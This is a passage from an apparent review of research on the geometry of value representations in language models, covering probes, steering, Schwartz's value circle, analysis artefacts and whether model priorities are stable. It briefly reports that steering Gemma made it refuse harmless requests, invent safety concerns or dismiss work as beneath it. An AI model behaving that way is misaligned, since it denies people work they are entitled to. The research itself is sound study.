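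A probe could pass the first test just by recognising topics the model tends to avoid. To check this, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector summarising its content. The encoder probe predicted utilities less well than the first probe, and the gap widened on unseen topics. The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, though it was not trained to, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. This result is weaker evidence because the encoder probe separated them about as well.

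In the second test, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the instructions. After prompts such as "you adore cheese", changes in the vector's readings for the relevant tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In another experiment, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to add or remove an interest. Among 50 tasks, the one that matched the interest showed the largest change in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

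One version of this test used a prompt telling the model to be an evil persona, a character who enjoys cruelty. The researchers took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and inserted a compliant reply after each request. Without the persona, Gemma's preference vector scored the harmless versions 4.52 points higher. With the persona, it scored the harmful versions 1.15 points higher. The encoder probe was given the same text, including the persona prompt, and still scored the harmless versions higher.

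This suggests that the persona reuses the default assistant's direction to represent its own preferences. The same vector also predicted which tasks the evil persona would choose, with a correlation of 0.24. That is weak, but a vector that encoded only the assistant's preferences should have done worse, because the persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. But the clean reversal appeared only on Gemma, at the end of the model's reply. On Qwen, and at the end of the user's message on both models, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank without reversing.

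The third test produced the largest effect. At layer 23 of Gemma, the researchers added the vector to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other's. The probability that the model chose the first task ranged from about 0.01 to 0.99, depending on the vector's sign and size. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The vector also changed the model's choices under six other personas, including the evil one, with an average range of 0.05 to 0.95.

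Steering failed on Qwen in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Pushes of the size that worked on Gemma changed the probability by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, and much larger pushes changed it by at most 0.17. Yet the probe predicted Qwen's preferences slightly better than Gemma's. So a direction that predicts choices well may still have little effect on them.

Even on Gemma, the vector is not essential to the model's choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98–99% of choices stayed the same, and removing a random direction disrupted more choices than that. They also found other directions that predicted preferences on familiar topics, and they claim only that a direction with these properties exists, not that it is the only one.

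The preference vector captures how the model rates an option, reducing everything about a task to one number. That number is useful for predicting choices, but it is little evidence of how values are arranged. A model could represent security and benevolence at different points on a curved surface and still combine them into a single score before choosing.

### From definitions to decisions

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for each value on their own list: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. For each value, they trained a linear probe on short abstract passages, about half related to the value. GPT-4o had scored every word in these passages from 0 to 6 for how strongly the word evoked the value.

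The researchers then applied the probes to concrete stories. In six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, each probe generally gave higher scores to stories about its own value than to stories about the other values. A direction learned from discussions of curiosity can therefore help detect curiosity in a story about what someone did.

The probes also identified the right values in the models' reasoning about decisions, but this test was easier than it sounds. The researchers obtained that reasoning by asking each model to analyse the situation only from the perspective of human values, which encourages it to name those values openly.

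Steering along the same directions changed the models' judgements about concrete cases. In one story, a baker whose son is a soldier always gives soldiers an extra bun. Qwen3-8B initially classified the story as unrelated to patriotism, but classified it as related after strong steering along the patriotism direction. Similar steering changed which of two actions the models chose in everyday dilemmas. For abstract passages, however, the average judgement stayed near 50% regardless of steering strength.

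Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract value concepts may be stable anchors that resist steering. A simpler explanation is that the models were already nearly certain whether each abstract passage was related or unrelated. The researchers removed such clear-cut cases from the concrete tests but not from the abstract one, so the difference may come from how they selected the texts.

Steering also produced some poor judgements. Steering along the courage direction led Qwen3-8B to identify courage in a story that describes its scientist as driven by ego, not courage. The direction may make a model more likely to identify a value in a text without making it better at judging whether the value is there.

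### Adding one value, then several

If a value's strength is distance along a line, a researcher can calculate exactly how far to push a model along it. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) use this idea to steer models towards Schwartz's ten values. Abootorabi and colleagues also treat each value as a direction in their steering vectors for twenty values.

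Jin and colleagues first had to separate values from topics. When they asked GPT-4o for texts that did and did not express security, the positive examples were full of words such as "digital" and "financial". A probe trained on them would partly learn those topics. So they asked GPT-4o to write each negative example by reversing the value in a positive one and keeping everything else as similar as possible. In one pair, a school principal introduces an anti-bullying programme in one text and decides against it in the other.

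A linear probe trained on these pairs gives each activation a score for the value. The method pushes the activation along the probe's direction by the smallest distance that brings the score up to a chosen target:

distance = (target score − current score) / length of the probe's weight vector

If the score already meets the target, the method leaves the activation unchanged. A separate classifier, the gate, switches steering off when the user's question is unrelated to the value. Steering without the gate lowered Llama-2-7b-chat's score on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 0.476 to 0.272, while steering with the gate lowered it only to 0.455.

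On questions that did involve values, three human judges found that the steered answers put the intended value first in 79–87% of cases, compared with 47–52% for contrastive activation addition and 30–43% for telling the model to play a person with that value. Steering also worked when the prompt told the model to violate the value.

The vectors were related to each other, as the structure claim predicts, but only partly in the way Schwartz's theory suggests. In a middle layer, the cosine was 0.70 between benevolence and universalism, which are neighbours on the circle, but it was also 0.51 between security and self-direction, which should conflict. Centring the published cosines lowers the cosine between security and self-direction to about 0.08, and the one between power and universalism from 0.04 to about −0.42. So part of the mismatch with Schwartz comes from something all ten vectors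 share, but security and self-direction still aren't opposites after centring.

A harder test is whether several values can be combined. Jin and colleagues report that their early attempts to combine values in chosen proportions suggested existing methods may work poorly. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, using a different set of six qualities. Three are common goals for AI assistants (honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness), and three describe style (coherence, complexity and verbosity).

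Ma and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each attention head in six models. For each of honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and coherence, fewer than 3% of heads in Qwen3-8B had probes above 80% accuracy. Suppressing the most accurate 15% of honesty heads in Llama 3.1 8B cut the share of honest answers from 61% to 14%, while suppressing the same number of random heads cut it to 41%.

Some heads were among the best for more than one quality, so the researchers could compare directions within the same head. Harmlessness and helpfulness were 64 to 72 degrees apart on average, depending on the model. Honesty and harmlessness averaged between 87 and 94 degrees apart, though a few heads had clearly wider angles. Ma and colleagues read those wider angles as a possible conflict between honesty and harmlessness. The evidence for a conflict is thin, because even the highest average, 94 degrees,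 is a cosine of only −0.07, which is close to no relationship.

To steer towards several qualities at once, a weighted sum of the directions was added to each head. In Llama 3.1 8B, on one set of 200 questions, this raised harmlessness from 58% to 64%, honesty from 62% to 64% and helpfulness from 62% to 68%. In Qwen3-8B, honesty and helpfulness rose by two percentage points each, but harmlessness fell from 66% to 60%. With so few questions, differences this small could be chance. The results suggest that adding directions can work, but they don't show that the effects add up as precisely as the formula implies.

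### What curvature would have to add

The main argument for straight directions is that linear methods already do much of what a theory of value representations should do. A single weighted sum of a model's activations predicts which tasks it will choose, and adding a vector to those activations can change the choice. A curve has more adjustable parameters than a line, so it will usually fit the same data at least as well. A better fit alone is therefore not a reason to prefer the curve, which should also predict something that straight directions miss. Early measurements of emotion representations look nearly flat, which suggests that the simpler description may be adequate in many cases.

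Jin and colleagues make a version of this argument. They acknowledge the evidence that some features need at least two dimensions, but reply that the linear hypothesis does not fail for their purposes because their steering works.

Linear probes and steering can succeed even when the representation is curved, as a probe did on Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts, so their success does not show that values are straight directions. A linear probe measures only position along one line. If values lie on Schwartz's ring, a probe pointing towards benevolence would still give high readings for benevolence and its neighbours and low readings for the opposite values, just as an ordinary benevolence direction would.

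The curve shows up only when researchers look at several readings together. If texts lie on a ring of radius 1, the squares of a text's readings on two perpendicular axes must add up to 1. A text that scores 0 on the axis from power to benevolence must then score 1 or −1 on the other axis. If the two readings were independent, a text could score 0 on both.

Differences in how strongly texts express a value could hide a ring. If weaker expression moves an activation towards the centre, as hedged sentences about weekdays did in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, a mix of weak and strong texts will fill in the ring and make a flat disc, which the linear view also predicts for two axes. To find a ring, researchers would have to compare texts that express their values equally strongly. A ring that bends out of its plane would be easier to tell from a disc, because its height at each point would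 depend on the other two coordinates. On the linear view, that height would be a third strength that could vary independently.

Steering can also fail to distinguish a ring from a straight line. A straight push from power to benevolence passes through the empty middle of the ring but can still end at a valid point on the other side, so comparing only the two ends cannot reveal the shape. Very small pushes don't reveal it either, because any smooth curve looks straight close up. Ma and colleagues' mathematical argument that value directions can be combined relies on this local straightness.

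The preference vector has less simple effects in open conversation than in choices between two tasks. Gemma refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns when pushed in the negative direction. It cooperated with no push, and turned down work as beneath it when pushed in the positive direction. Gilg and colleagues interpret this as a single scale of attitude, from anxious to disdainful. Cooperation was highest in the middle of the scale, so a model's position on a straight scale can matter even if moving further along it doesn't produce more of the same behaviour.

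## The view that the geometry comes from text, not from values

The arrangement of value content, whether straight or curved, might come from how people use value words. A model's vectors for tradition and conformity could be close just because texts often mention the two together, even if neither value affects what the model chooses.

This view is compatible with the claims about structure, low dimension and curvature, but it challenges the inference from an orderly geometry to the model's own priorities.

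### How word counts produce a circle

The most developed version of the argument is about time and place rather than values. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If two words have frequencies Pᵢ and Pⱼ, they would occur together by chance at a rate of Pᵢ × Pⱼ. The paper compares the actual rate, Pᵢⱼ, with this chance rate, using a measure close to log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ). The measure is positive for words that occur together more often than chance predicts and negative for words that do so less often.

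These numbers fill a square table with one row and one column per word. Multiplying the table by one of its eigenvectors, a list with one number per word, gives the same list scaled by a constant called the eigenvalue. Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a single fixed vector, learn the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and these become the main principal components of the word vectors.

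Now suppose that the association between two months depends only on the time between them. January and March then have the same entry as June and August. Call the entry for months d apart C(d), and try a wave as the list of numbers, so that month n gets cos(kn). For a wave that repeats once a year, k is 30 degrees. When you multiply the table by this list, the two months at distance d from month n contribute

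C(d) × [cos k(n + d) + cos k(n − d)] = 2C(d) × cos(kd) × cos(kn)

Every distance gives a multiple of cos(kn), so the total is the original wave times a constant. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the matching sine wave. The same holds for waves that repeat twice a year, three times a year and so on. The function C affects only the eigenvalues.

For example, suppose C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation. The eigenvalue is then about 1.98 for the once-a-year waves, 0.98 for the twice-a-year waves and 0.61 for the three-times-a-year waves. After centring, the first two principal components account for 44% of the variation. They place month n at an angle of 30n degrees, so the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. The next two components account for another 22% and add a ripple that rises and falls twice around the circle, much like the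 bends that Modell and colleagues found in Mistral 7B's circle of months.

The theory predicts an open, rippled curve for historical years, which do not wrap around. Karkada and colleagues found that its predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, larger text embedding models and the internal representations of language models.

They also tested whether the circle depends on passages that mention two months together. They took counts for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, deleted all the entries for pairs of months, and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the plot leaves out May, which is also a common verb). The similarities between the month vectors also came close to the deleted entries.

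The months still form a circle after the entries pairing them with each other are deleted, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In the researchers' mathematical model, each seasonal word is most frequent at its own time of year. The association between two words depends only on the gap between their peaks, so the symmetry follows from the season's influence on vocabulary. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, and the pairs of months fill only 144 entries in the table, so deleting those entries barely changes the leading eigenvectors.

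Each value has its typical topics, so a value's position on Schwartz's circle might shape vocabulary the way the time of year does. If the associations between the words for those topics depended only on distance around the circle, word counts alone would produce a ring of values. Removing every sentence that names two values would not eliminate the ring.

Karkada and colleagues did not test this, and value words may well lack the necessary symmetry. People often mention conflicting values together, as in debates about security and freedom. That would strengthen the association between values that Schwartz places far apart, and could partly explain why Jin and colleagues' vectors for security and self-direction were more similar than Schwartz's theory predicts.

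### A value circle from questionnaire sentences

The best evidence that text alone can produce a value circle comes from a study of questionnaire statements. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used text embedding models to turn the 57 statements of the Revised Portrait Value Questionnaire into vectors. The questionnaire measures 19 values with three statements each. One statement, for example, describes a person who finds it important to have a good time. People normally say how much they resemble the person described, but Pellert and colleagues collected no answers.

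Raw embeddings are nearly all similar to one another because the statements share so much wording and style. The researchers therefore subtracted the average of all 57 vectors from each one, a method they call SQuID. This centring always makes some correlations negative, whatever the statements are about, so the evidence is in which pairs become negative.

With the best of five embedding models, the similarities between values had a correlation of 0.74 with those in survey data from 49 countries. The comparison covered 171 pairs of values, and the embeddings explained 55% of the variance in the human data. The embeddings of statements about the same value were also at least as consistent with each other as people's answers to those statements. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency, averaged 0.77 for the embeddings, 0.70 for the human data and about zero for random vectors.

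The researchers then mapped the 19 values in two dimensions, and the values formed a rough circle. Universalism was roughly opposite power, and self-direction roughly opposite conformity. After they rotated the map to fit the human one, the two maps' coordinates had similarities of 0.88 and 0.82, which psychologists conventionally call fair. Stimulation was closer to hedonism than it is in the survey data.

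The embedding models' training data may include the questionnaire and Schwartz's theory, because both are public. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much. It matters even less for interpreting value circles, since a circle memorised from psychology papers would also be no evidence of the model's priorities.

A claim to have found a value circle in a model's activations therefore needs a text-embedding baseline. Suppose the similarities between value vectors in a language model correlate at 0.70 with human survey data. Embeddings of the questionnaire's wording already reach 0.74, so the researcher would have to embed the same texts that produced the value vectors and show that the activations predict the human data better than those embeddings do, or predict something the embeddings don't. Gilg and colleagues' preference study included a baseline of this kind.

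The baseline is itself limited because the best embedding model in the study has seven billion parameters and was trained on large amounts of text. If it matches the activations, the circle probably reflects meaning rather than priorities, but co-occurrence counts alone may not be enough to produce it. Researchers could test this by also comparing the activations with word vectors computed directly from those counts.

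### Shapes that the analysis creates

Some circles come from the analysis instead of the text or the model. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that principal component analysis can turn smooth data into waves even when nothing in the data repeats. Dyer and Kording explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) that this happens with signals that change gradually over time or space, and with brief signals that start at slightly different moments. Plotting one of these waves against another often produces a neat shape that is tempting to interpret.

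Even a random walk, in which every step is independent of the last, has principal components that are waves. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that plotting these components against each other therefore gives the smooth arcs and loops known as Lissajous curves. The mathematics is similar to that of the months, because slow waves capture the most variation when nearby points are more alike than distant ones.

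A researcher could produce a value circle this way without noticing. For instance, the prompts for each value might share wording with the prompts for its neighbours on Schwartz's circle. The average activations would then change gradually from one value to the next, and the first two components would tend to show a ring. Smoothing the activations along an assumed order of values before plotting would have a similar effect.

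In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) explain that phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and the slower waves explain more of the variance. But Karkada and colleagues predict the same pattern for months, where the cycle is real. Researchers therefore cannot use the pattern alone to tell a real ring from an artefact, and they need independent evidence. Carroll and colleagues, for example, trusted a turning point in their plot only because the model's errors on new tasks turned at the same stage of training.

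Scaling vectors to length one is a simpler source of false curvature, because the scaled vectors all lie on a sphere, whatever they represent. Researchers often scale vectors this way before comparing directions, since cosine similarity ignores length.

In two dimensions, scaling vectors to length 1 can turn a flat sheet into a ring. If a model has two independent sliders, one for openness and one for concern for others, a text with strengths 0.3 and 0.4 should be halfway between the centre and a text with strengths 0.6 and 0.8. After scaling, both are at (0.6, 0.8), on the edge of a circle. Every other text also moves to the edge, except one exactly at the centre, which has no direction. The scaling therefore creates the empty middle that should distinguish a ring from a sheet.

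Scaling vectors to length one also distorts comparisons of distance. Two such vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart in a straight line and 1.57 apart along the sphere. Random vectors show this gap too, so it is not evidence of curvature in the data. Keeping the original lengths avoids the problem, and running the same analysis on random vectors shows how large it is.

### One axis for several kinds of good

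A direction that separates benevolence from power might just track how good something sounds, rather than either value, because people tend to praise benevolence and criticise the pursuit of power. Subtracting the average of all the value vectors doesn't solve this, because it removes only what the values share equally, and some values sound better than others.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that models mix up different kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set of 68 sentences, they kept the actions and added an irrelevant object, such as a watch, at four price levels. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

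In several open models, ratings of morality and grammar were clearly correlated, at 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar score of −3.77, and a sentence about paying for clean water projects 9.29. Its ratings of economic value were even more closely related to morality, correlating at 0.73 with how moral people found the action and at only 0.30 with the logarithm of the object's price. Morality didn't affect the closed models' grammar ratings, but it did affect the economic value ratings of some, including GPT-5.4 nano.

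Morality affected the models' ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price had almost no effect on their ratings of morality.

Cho and colleagues found a similar overlap inside the models. They built a direction for each kind of good by contrasting good and bad examples. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75. Both base models and models trained to follow instructions showed such overlaps. The researchers suspect that the overlap arises partly because people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and objects, and that later training reinforces it.

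The results do not fit a single axis of goodness, though. In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and economic directions were positively related at layer 9 (0.37) but strongly negatively related at layer 17 (−0.80), where sentences that scored as more moral also scored as cheaper. A researcher who looked at only one of these layers would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. Comparing value directions with directions for matched non-moral concepts helps, but the comparison can rule out a general goodness axis only if those concepts differ in how good they sound.

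### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even a structure that exists in the activations may play no part in the model's computations. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that methods which study activations in isolation tend to find features of the activations, which help describe how the activations are distributed, instead of features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

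One of its examples is a model that calculates something from two numbers. Every pair in the data happens to fall on a complicated curve, but the model treats the two numbers as unrelated. An analyst would find the curve in the activations and might think it important, although it comes entirely from the data.

Values could work the same way. If nearly all the texts in a study express some value strongly, few activations will lie in the middle of the value plane, and the plot will show a ring. Later layers may still read the two axes separately, and would then handle a point in the middle as easily as any other.

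A sparse autoencoder can also miss the features a model uses. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Because a sparse autoencoder is trained to keep few features active, it will tend to learn one feature for each of the four combinations and miss colour and shape. Likewise, it might learn separate features for security, conformity and tradition and miss a single conservation axis that the model uses. Apollo Research suggests using more information about the computation, such as activations from several layers, gradients (which measure how much the output depends on each activation) or the model's weights.

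A related criticism applies to scores that compare two sets of representations. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers list how similar each pair of items is in one system, do the same for a second system, and correlate the two lists. Pellert and colleagues' correlation of 0.74 between embeddings and survey data is a score of this type. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such scores can miss.

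They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In one group, an extra training goal pushed each neuron to specialise in a single digit. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate, and RSA did not distinguish them, with scores of 0.958 and 0.961. CKA, another common measure, gave 0.976 for both. But a measure of how the neurons divided the task fell from 0.958 to 0.502, and the specialised networks did slightly worse on heavily blurred images (28% correct instead of 32%). They found the same insensitivity in recordings from mouse brains and in a vision transformer, an image model related to language models.

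A high RSA score against Schwartz's circle therefore does not show that a model processes values as people do, or that two models with matching maps work alike. But the criticism does not refute the claim that values have a geometric structure in the model, because that claim is about similarities between value representations, which RSA does measure. Bertram and colleagues say that their results limit the conclusions RSA scores can support but do not invalidate the scores.

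### When structure from text still matters

Language models learn almost everything they represent from text, so a structure isn't irrelevant just because it comes from word statistics. Karkada and colleagues present their theory as an account of where the shapes come from, and they say the shapes matter because models use them. For example, their theory derives the circle of months from word counts, and Engels and colleagues changed models' answers by moving activations around that circle.

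Value entanglement also affects behaviour. Cho and colleagues reversed the part of each activation that lay along the moral direction while Qwen2.5 7B rated the economic value of objects. The correlation between its ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer. Ratings of grammar also became more accurate, but ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change. So moral content had been interfering with judgements of economic value and grammar, even though the overlap probably began with the way people use words. Removing the moral direction did not reliably improve the ratings, and the researchers are unsure why reversing it did.

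Interventions can also distinguish a real shape from an artefact. Kitouni and colleagues trained models to predict properties of atomic nuclei and found that the vectors for the numbers of protons and neutrons formed a helix. To test whether the helix was an artefact, they set all but the first few principal components to zero, and the models remained nearly as accurate. When they stretched the helix, the predictions shifted by a constant amount, and when they widened it, the bends in the predicted values became sharper. Changes to an artefact would be unlikely to have such orderly effects.

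Readers of the Apollo Research post proposed some easier checks. One is to train a second probe on shuffled labels. If the second probe works about as well as the first, the probe is flexible enough to find almost anything. Another is to replace the model's weights with random ones and repeat the analysis. If a value ring still appears, it must come from the texts or the method, since the randomised model has learned nothing. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the best direction for reading a property is often not the best one for changing it. This may partly explain why Gilg and colleagues could predict Qwen's preferences but barely steer them.

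It also matters which behaviour an intervention changes. Moving activations around a ring of values might change how a model continues other people's speeches without changing which of two tasks it picks for itself.

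## The view that models have no stable values to map

Researchers can map a model's own priorities only if those priorities stay stable long enough to measure. Suppose a model favours security over privacy when the options are labelled A and B, but reverses its choice when the labels are swapped. Its activations may still have an orderly geometry, but the model has no single ranking of values for that geometry to describe.

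The objection that models have no stable values concerns how they prioritise values. A model that chooses erratically between tradition and freedom may still recognise an appeal to tradition every time. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for the claim about use than for the claims about structure, dimension and curvature.

### Answers that change with the wording

In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared three common ways of eliciting a model's values. They asked models 206 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family is in life. The first method measures the probability of each option's letter, the second measures the probability of the complete answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", and the third has the model write ten answers and counts how often it picks each option.

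The researchers then changed details that should not matter. They wrote the start of the model's reply, or first showed it an unrelated example question about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the option labels or replaced the letters with digits. Under all three methods, the models' preferred answers often changed. Scoring complete answers was the most stable method overall, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. For some models, more than half of the answers could change depending on whether the researchers looked up the letter "A" or the letter with a space before it, which are different tokens.

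A method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but uninformative, so Shen and colleagues also tested whether the answers predict how models judge actions. They had GPT-4-turbo write short scenarios, each with two actions that reflect opposite answers to a survey question. In one, a spouse suggests bringing elderly parents to live with the couple, and the main character either prepares a room or proposes a care facility nearby. The models rated each action separately.

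The correlation between survey answers and ratings was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so the answers usually explained no more than about 9% of the variation in ratings. Two Qwen models reached about 0.4 when they answered in writing, while some smaller models showed no significant correlation or a negative one. Noisy measurements lower any correlation, although the researchers reduced the noise by averaging over wordings and option orders. The models rated what a fictional person did, so the experiment compares two kinds of stated opinion and doesn't test how a model itself acts.

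The length of an answer matters too. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) studied five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,360 everyday dilemmas and a list of 301 values. In the short version, the model chose one of two actions. They estimated its values with an algorithm designed to rate players in team games. The values behind the chosen action counted as the winning team, and a value that kept winning got a high rating. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those it favoured most, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

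The two sets of scores correlated weakly, and training the models as assistants improved the match only modestly. Even among the long answers, the values that came first often differed between lists of five arguments and longer lists.

Part of this mismatch probably comes from the measurements. The best opening argument for an essay isn't always the one that would decide the case, so a model with firm priorities could still order its arguments differently from its choices. Nair and Wang also asked for the same long answers ten times, and OLMo 7B's were inconsistent with one another, so they could hardly have agreed with its short answers.

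### Preferences that do not motivate

A defender of stable values could reply that these experiments measure preferences poorly. When researchers ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, its answers often fit a single ranking very well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed this for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were policies, numbers of animals saved, or numbers of people of a given religion or nationality saved. They fitted a utility to each outcome, much as Gilg and colleagues did for tasks, and used the utilities to predict held-out choices. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

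They then tested whether a model writes better when the reward is an outcome it ranks highly. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models judged which text was better without being told which outcome was at stake.

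The judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. A larger gap in utility didn't produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays.

The null result would mean little if the models were already writing as well as they could, or if the judges couldn't tell good work from bad. Zhou and Ackerman ruled out both explanations with other changes to the prompt:

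| Comparison | How often the first text won |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The plea for effort had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. A model can therefore have a coherent ranking of outcomes that does not act as an incentive.

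This is strong evidence against treating a fitted utility as a general motive, though the ranking could still have some influence outside the choice test. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The harmful outcomes also made the writing worse, so the content of an outcome can affect quality. The researchers chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so they may be a special case. Assistants may also learn to put in the effort the user asks for, whatever they prefer.

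An experiment on the geometry of values therefore has to specify which behaviour it is about. For example, the preference vector controlled which of two tasks Gemma chose, but we can't infer from that whether it would affect how well Gemma did them.

### Where order does appear

Other behavioural studies find more order. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models the 57-statement questionnaire whose wording Pellert and colleagues embedded. Each model answered it 300 times under each of several prompts. The researchers correlated the scores for the 19 values across those runs, drew a two-dimensional map from the correlations and measured its distance from the human map, where 0 is a perfect match.

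With plain instructions, the distance was between 0.42 and 0.92, depending on the model and the randomness setting. On average, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, though people rank it sixteenth, and ranked caring for those close to it eighteenth, though people rank that first. Other prompts told the model to answer as a person who holds one particular value, such as protecting nature. Across runs with different values in the prompt, the distance fell to between 0.10 and 0.23, and the familiar circle appeared.

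The failure under plain instructions is weak evidence that models lack values. Schwartz's circle describes how priorities vary across people, so one person who filled in the questionnaire 300 times wouldn't produce it either. The 300 sets of answers given under plain instructions were nearly identical, which left little variation to correlate.

The success with the other prompt has a simple explanation. In nearly every model, scores were highest for the value named in the prompt and fell smoothly with distance around Schwartz's circle, roughly like a cosine wave. Suppose the prompt names the value at angle t, and the value at angle a then gets the score cos(a − t). If t takes evenly spaced positions around the whole circle, the average product of the scores for two values at angles a and b is

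average of cos(a − t) × cos(b − t) = ½ cos(a − b)

Each value's scores have a variance of ½, so the correlation between the two values is cos(a − b), which is the pattern of a perfect ring. The prompt names only one value, and the model supplies the rest of the profile. This shows that the model has learned which values go together in people, but not that it holds any of them.

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) forced models to make trade-offs. The researchers asked 35 people to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority, each with a fixed number of places. Twelve models each ranked the same statements ten times at each of two randomness settings, and the researchers divided each ranking into the same columns.

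When given the same prompt repeatedly, two Qwen3 models produced identical rankings every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings correlated at 0.98 or more, but GPT-5.1's correlated at only about 0.47. Repeating a prompt is an easy test of stability, since a model that always returned the statements in the order it received them would pass perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other.

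The models' arrangements of the statements were also unlike the human one. After the best possible rotation, the correlation was at most 0.37, and a comparison of the distances between statements gave at most 0.18. These low numbers are hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues built the two kinds of arrangement differently. The human one came from three viewpoints that summarised how the 35 people sorted the statements, while each model's came from the variation among its own repeated rankings, which may be mostly noise. The two Qwen3 models' rankings did not vary, so the method gave no arrangement for them. Comparing each model's average ranking with the closest human viewpoint avoids this problem but also shows little agreement, with a median correlation of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33.

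### Priorities that shift in regular ways

Changes in a model's priorities need not be random. For *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios around twelve pairs of values that conflict in Schwartz's theory. In one scenario, a country's wish to control a river conflicts with protecting the environment downstream. Ten models answered 1,440 questions based on these scenarios, and GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed a given value.

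The models' priorities in these conflicts differed from their answers to a standard questionnaire, but mostly in the same direction across models. Benevolence and tradition gained priority in all ten models, conformity lost priority in nine, and universalism lost priority in eight. When the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice in an emergency, security rose and hedonism fell in every model.

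Roles had a larger effect. The researchers asked each model to argue for one side of a conflict, argue for the other side, or decide without a role. For 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the value's score was highest when the model argued for it, lower without a role, and lowest when the model argued against it. An assistant that follows instructions should be able to argue either side, so this result is hardly surprising. But it shows that researchers can't treat a value expressed in response to one prompt as the model's own without checking other prompts.

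When prompts invited criticism of a value, all ten models criticised stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition. None was negative overall about self-direction or universalism, and half weren't negative about security or benevolence either. Some evaluations therefore seem fairly stable, but that doesn't mean the models prioritise those values when values conflict. In the emergency prompts, for example, self-direction usually lost priority.

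These results count against a single fixed ranking of values, but they don't show that priorities are arbitrary. If context changes priorities in the same way across models, a map that specified how context changes a model's position could still be useful.

### When the map itself moves

That assumes the map stays the same while the model's position on it changes. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found that context also moves the concepts. They use "manifold" to mean the cloud of activations that one word produces in different contexts, not a curve or sheet on which many values lie.

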